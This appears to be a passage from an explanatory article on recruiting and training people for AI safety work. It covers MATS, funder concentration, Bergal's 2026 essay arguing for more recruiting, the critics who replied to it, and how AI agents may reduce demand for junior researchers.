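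People in the field also disagree about whether to take safety jobs at OpenAI. In the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, one person argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work there, the more each one matters. Another replied that junior staff can change almost nothing, and that their presence lets the company advertise its concern for safety. The second argument seems stronger for a new graduate than for a senior researcher who can influence what the company releases.

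The broadest form of the complaint is that the early spread of concern about AI helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One reader of Bergal's essay thought that, if those companies count, recruiting people to work on AI risk has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that the same efforts also produced the movement that worries about catastrophes, and that without it the world would face the risks with less understanding and little extra time. Nobody can check that judgement of the past. It is easier to accept her prediction that any speed-up from new programmes will be small, given how much money and interest AI now attracts.

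### Fashionable topics and a few funders

Rapid recruitment can also leave a field with many people who think alike. MATS has acknowledged the risk that newcomers will defer to their mentors and stop questioning basic assumptions. It has fellows write research plans partly to prevent this. It also tells them to learn their mentors' views without automatically adopting them, and invites speakers who disagree. Several early fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged. MATS has not published a measure of whether its precautions make fellows think more independently.

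Employers and funders reward people for joining existing projects. In the 2024 interviews, funders of independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants, but preferred proposals on a few established topics to proposals on many new ones. As a result, staff are spread unevenly across topics. On McAleese's list, organisations classed under interpretability had 122 staff, while those working mainly on control had 11. The comparison is rough, because McAleese put each organisation in one category and so counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability.

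One reader of the 2024 report argued that when 100 researchers work on a topic, they have probably already solved its easiest problems. Its author replied that each of the main topics could absorb more than 100 additional Iterators if there were enough managers, and that many interviewees wanted dozens more. However, the interviewees already worked on those topics, and few research leaders would say their own subject had enough staff.

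The same few funders pay for much of the training and many of the jobs that follow. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and 30 to 60 people worldwide work as grantmakers in the field. A newcomer can therefore take a course, do a fellowship and join a non-profit that all depend on one donor's view of the problem. Critics had a similar fear about privately funded staff in Congress. Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp had heard that another training organisation had to choose research topics that the funder's staff liked to get funding. This account is second-hand, and the funder had turned down Ellen's own application.

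### The case for more recruiting

Bergal wrote her March 2026 essay because she thought too few people wanted to run programmes like these. She argues that someone who spends a short time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life nearly doubles what they would have achieved alone. She also says that many people now joining Apollo, Redwood, GovAI or Anthropic's safety teams could found a training organisation or help set its strategy, and would do more good that way.

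She granted that the argument depends on how easy it is to persuade talented people, and on what the recruiter would have achieved otherwise. It also depends on someone having time to supervise the recruit. By late 2025 the employers MATS interviewed had more good juniors than they could manage. A new programme that brings in experienced managers would ease the shortage of supervisors, but one that brings in more undergraduates could make it worse, especially if its founder would otherwise have become a supervisor.

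Bergal asked several people outside her team for their opinions. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and thought it very unclear which had worked better. But he considered MATS "at the very least competitive", and said that anyone who had followed a rule against working on it early would have been wrong. His praise is notable because he chose the other approach, although Redwood has also hired from MATS. Shlegeris was less sure about Bergal's advice to new staff. He didn't know how many of them could lead a training organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it.

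A reader added that donors who became rich through Anthropic would soon bring much more money into the field, which would then be short of good people and projects to spend it on. Another proposed that Coefficient Giving insure people who leave a job to start a programme, paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the programme failed and they couldn't find other decent work.

### AI agents and junior researchers

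Bergal's critics also questioned whether newcomers have time to become useful. One guessed that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, because the systems will improve faster than they do. The same critic would already put less money into courses for beginners.

One reply was that most people in AI safety do good by explaining the risks or influencing decisions, and very little through their research. The critic accepted that the argument was weaker for policy and communications. But newcomers usually get their first opportunities by being useful to a mentor, and a mentor with good AI agents has less reason to take on a beginner.

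Employers told MATS something similar. Some teams at leading AI companies let AI agents build whole software features. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code, but juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. Few employers had wanted Connectors in 2024, and MATS finds them the hardest to train. MATS had not systematically checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so a programme that redesigned itself around the new findings would be taking a risk.

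Bergal thinks the deadline matters mainly for work with school pupils. She has seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved. Hobbhahn started his first safety research seven years after reading *Superintelligence*. A student who reads the book today and takes as long would start in 2033.
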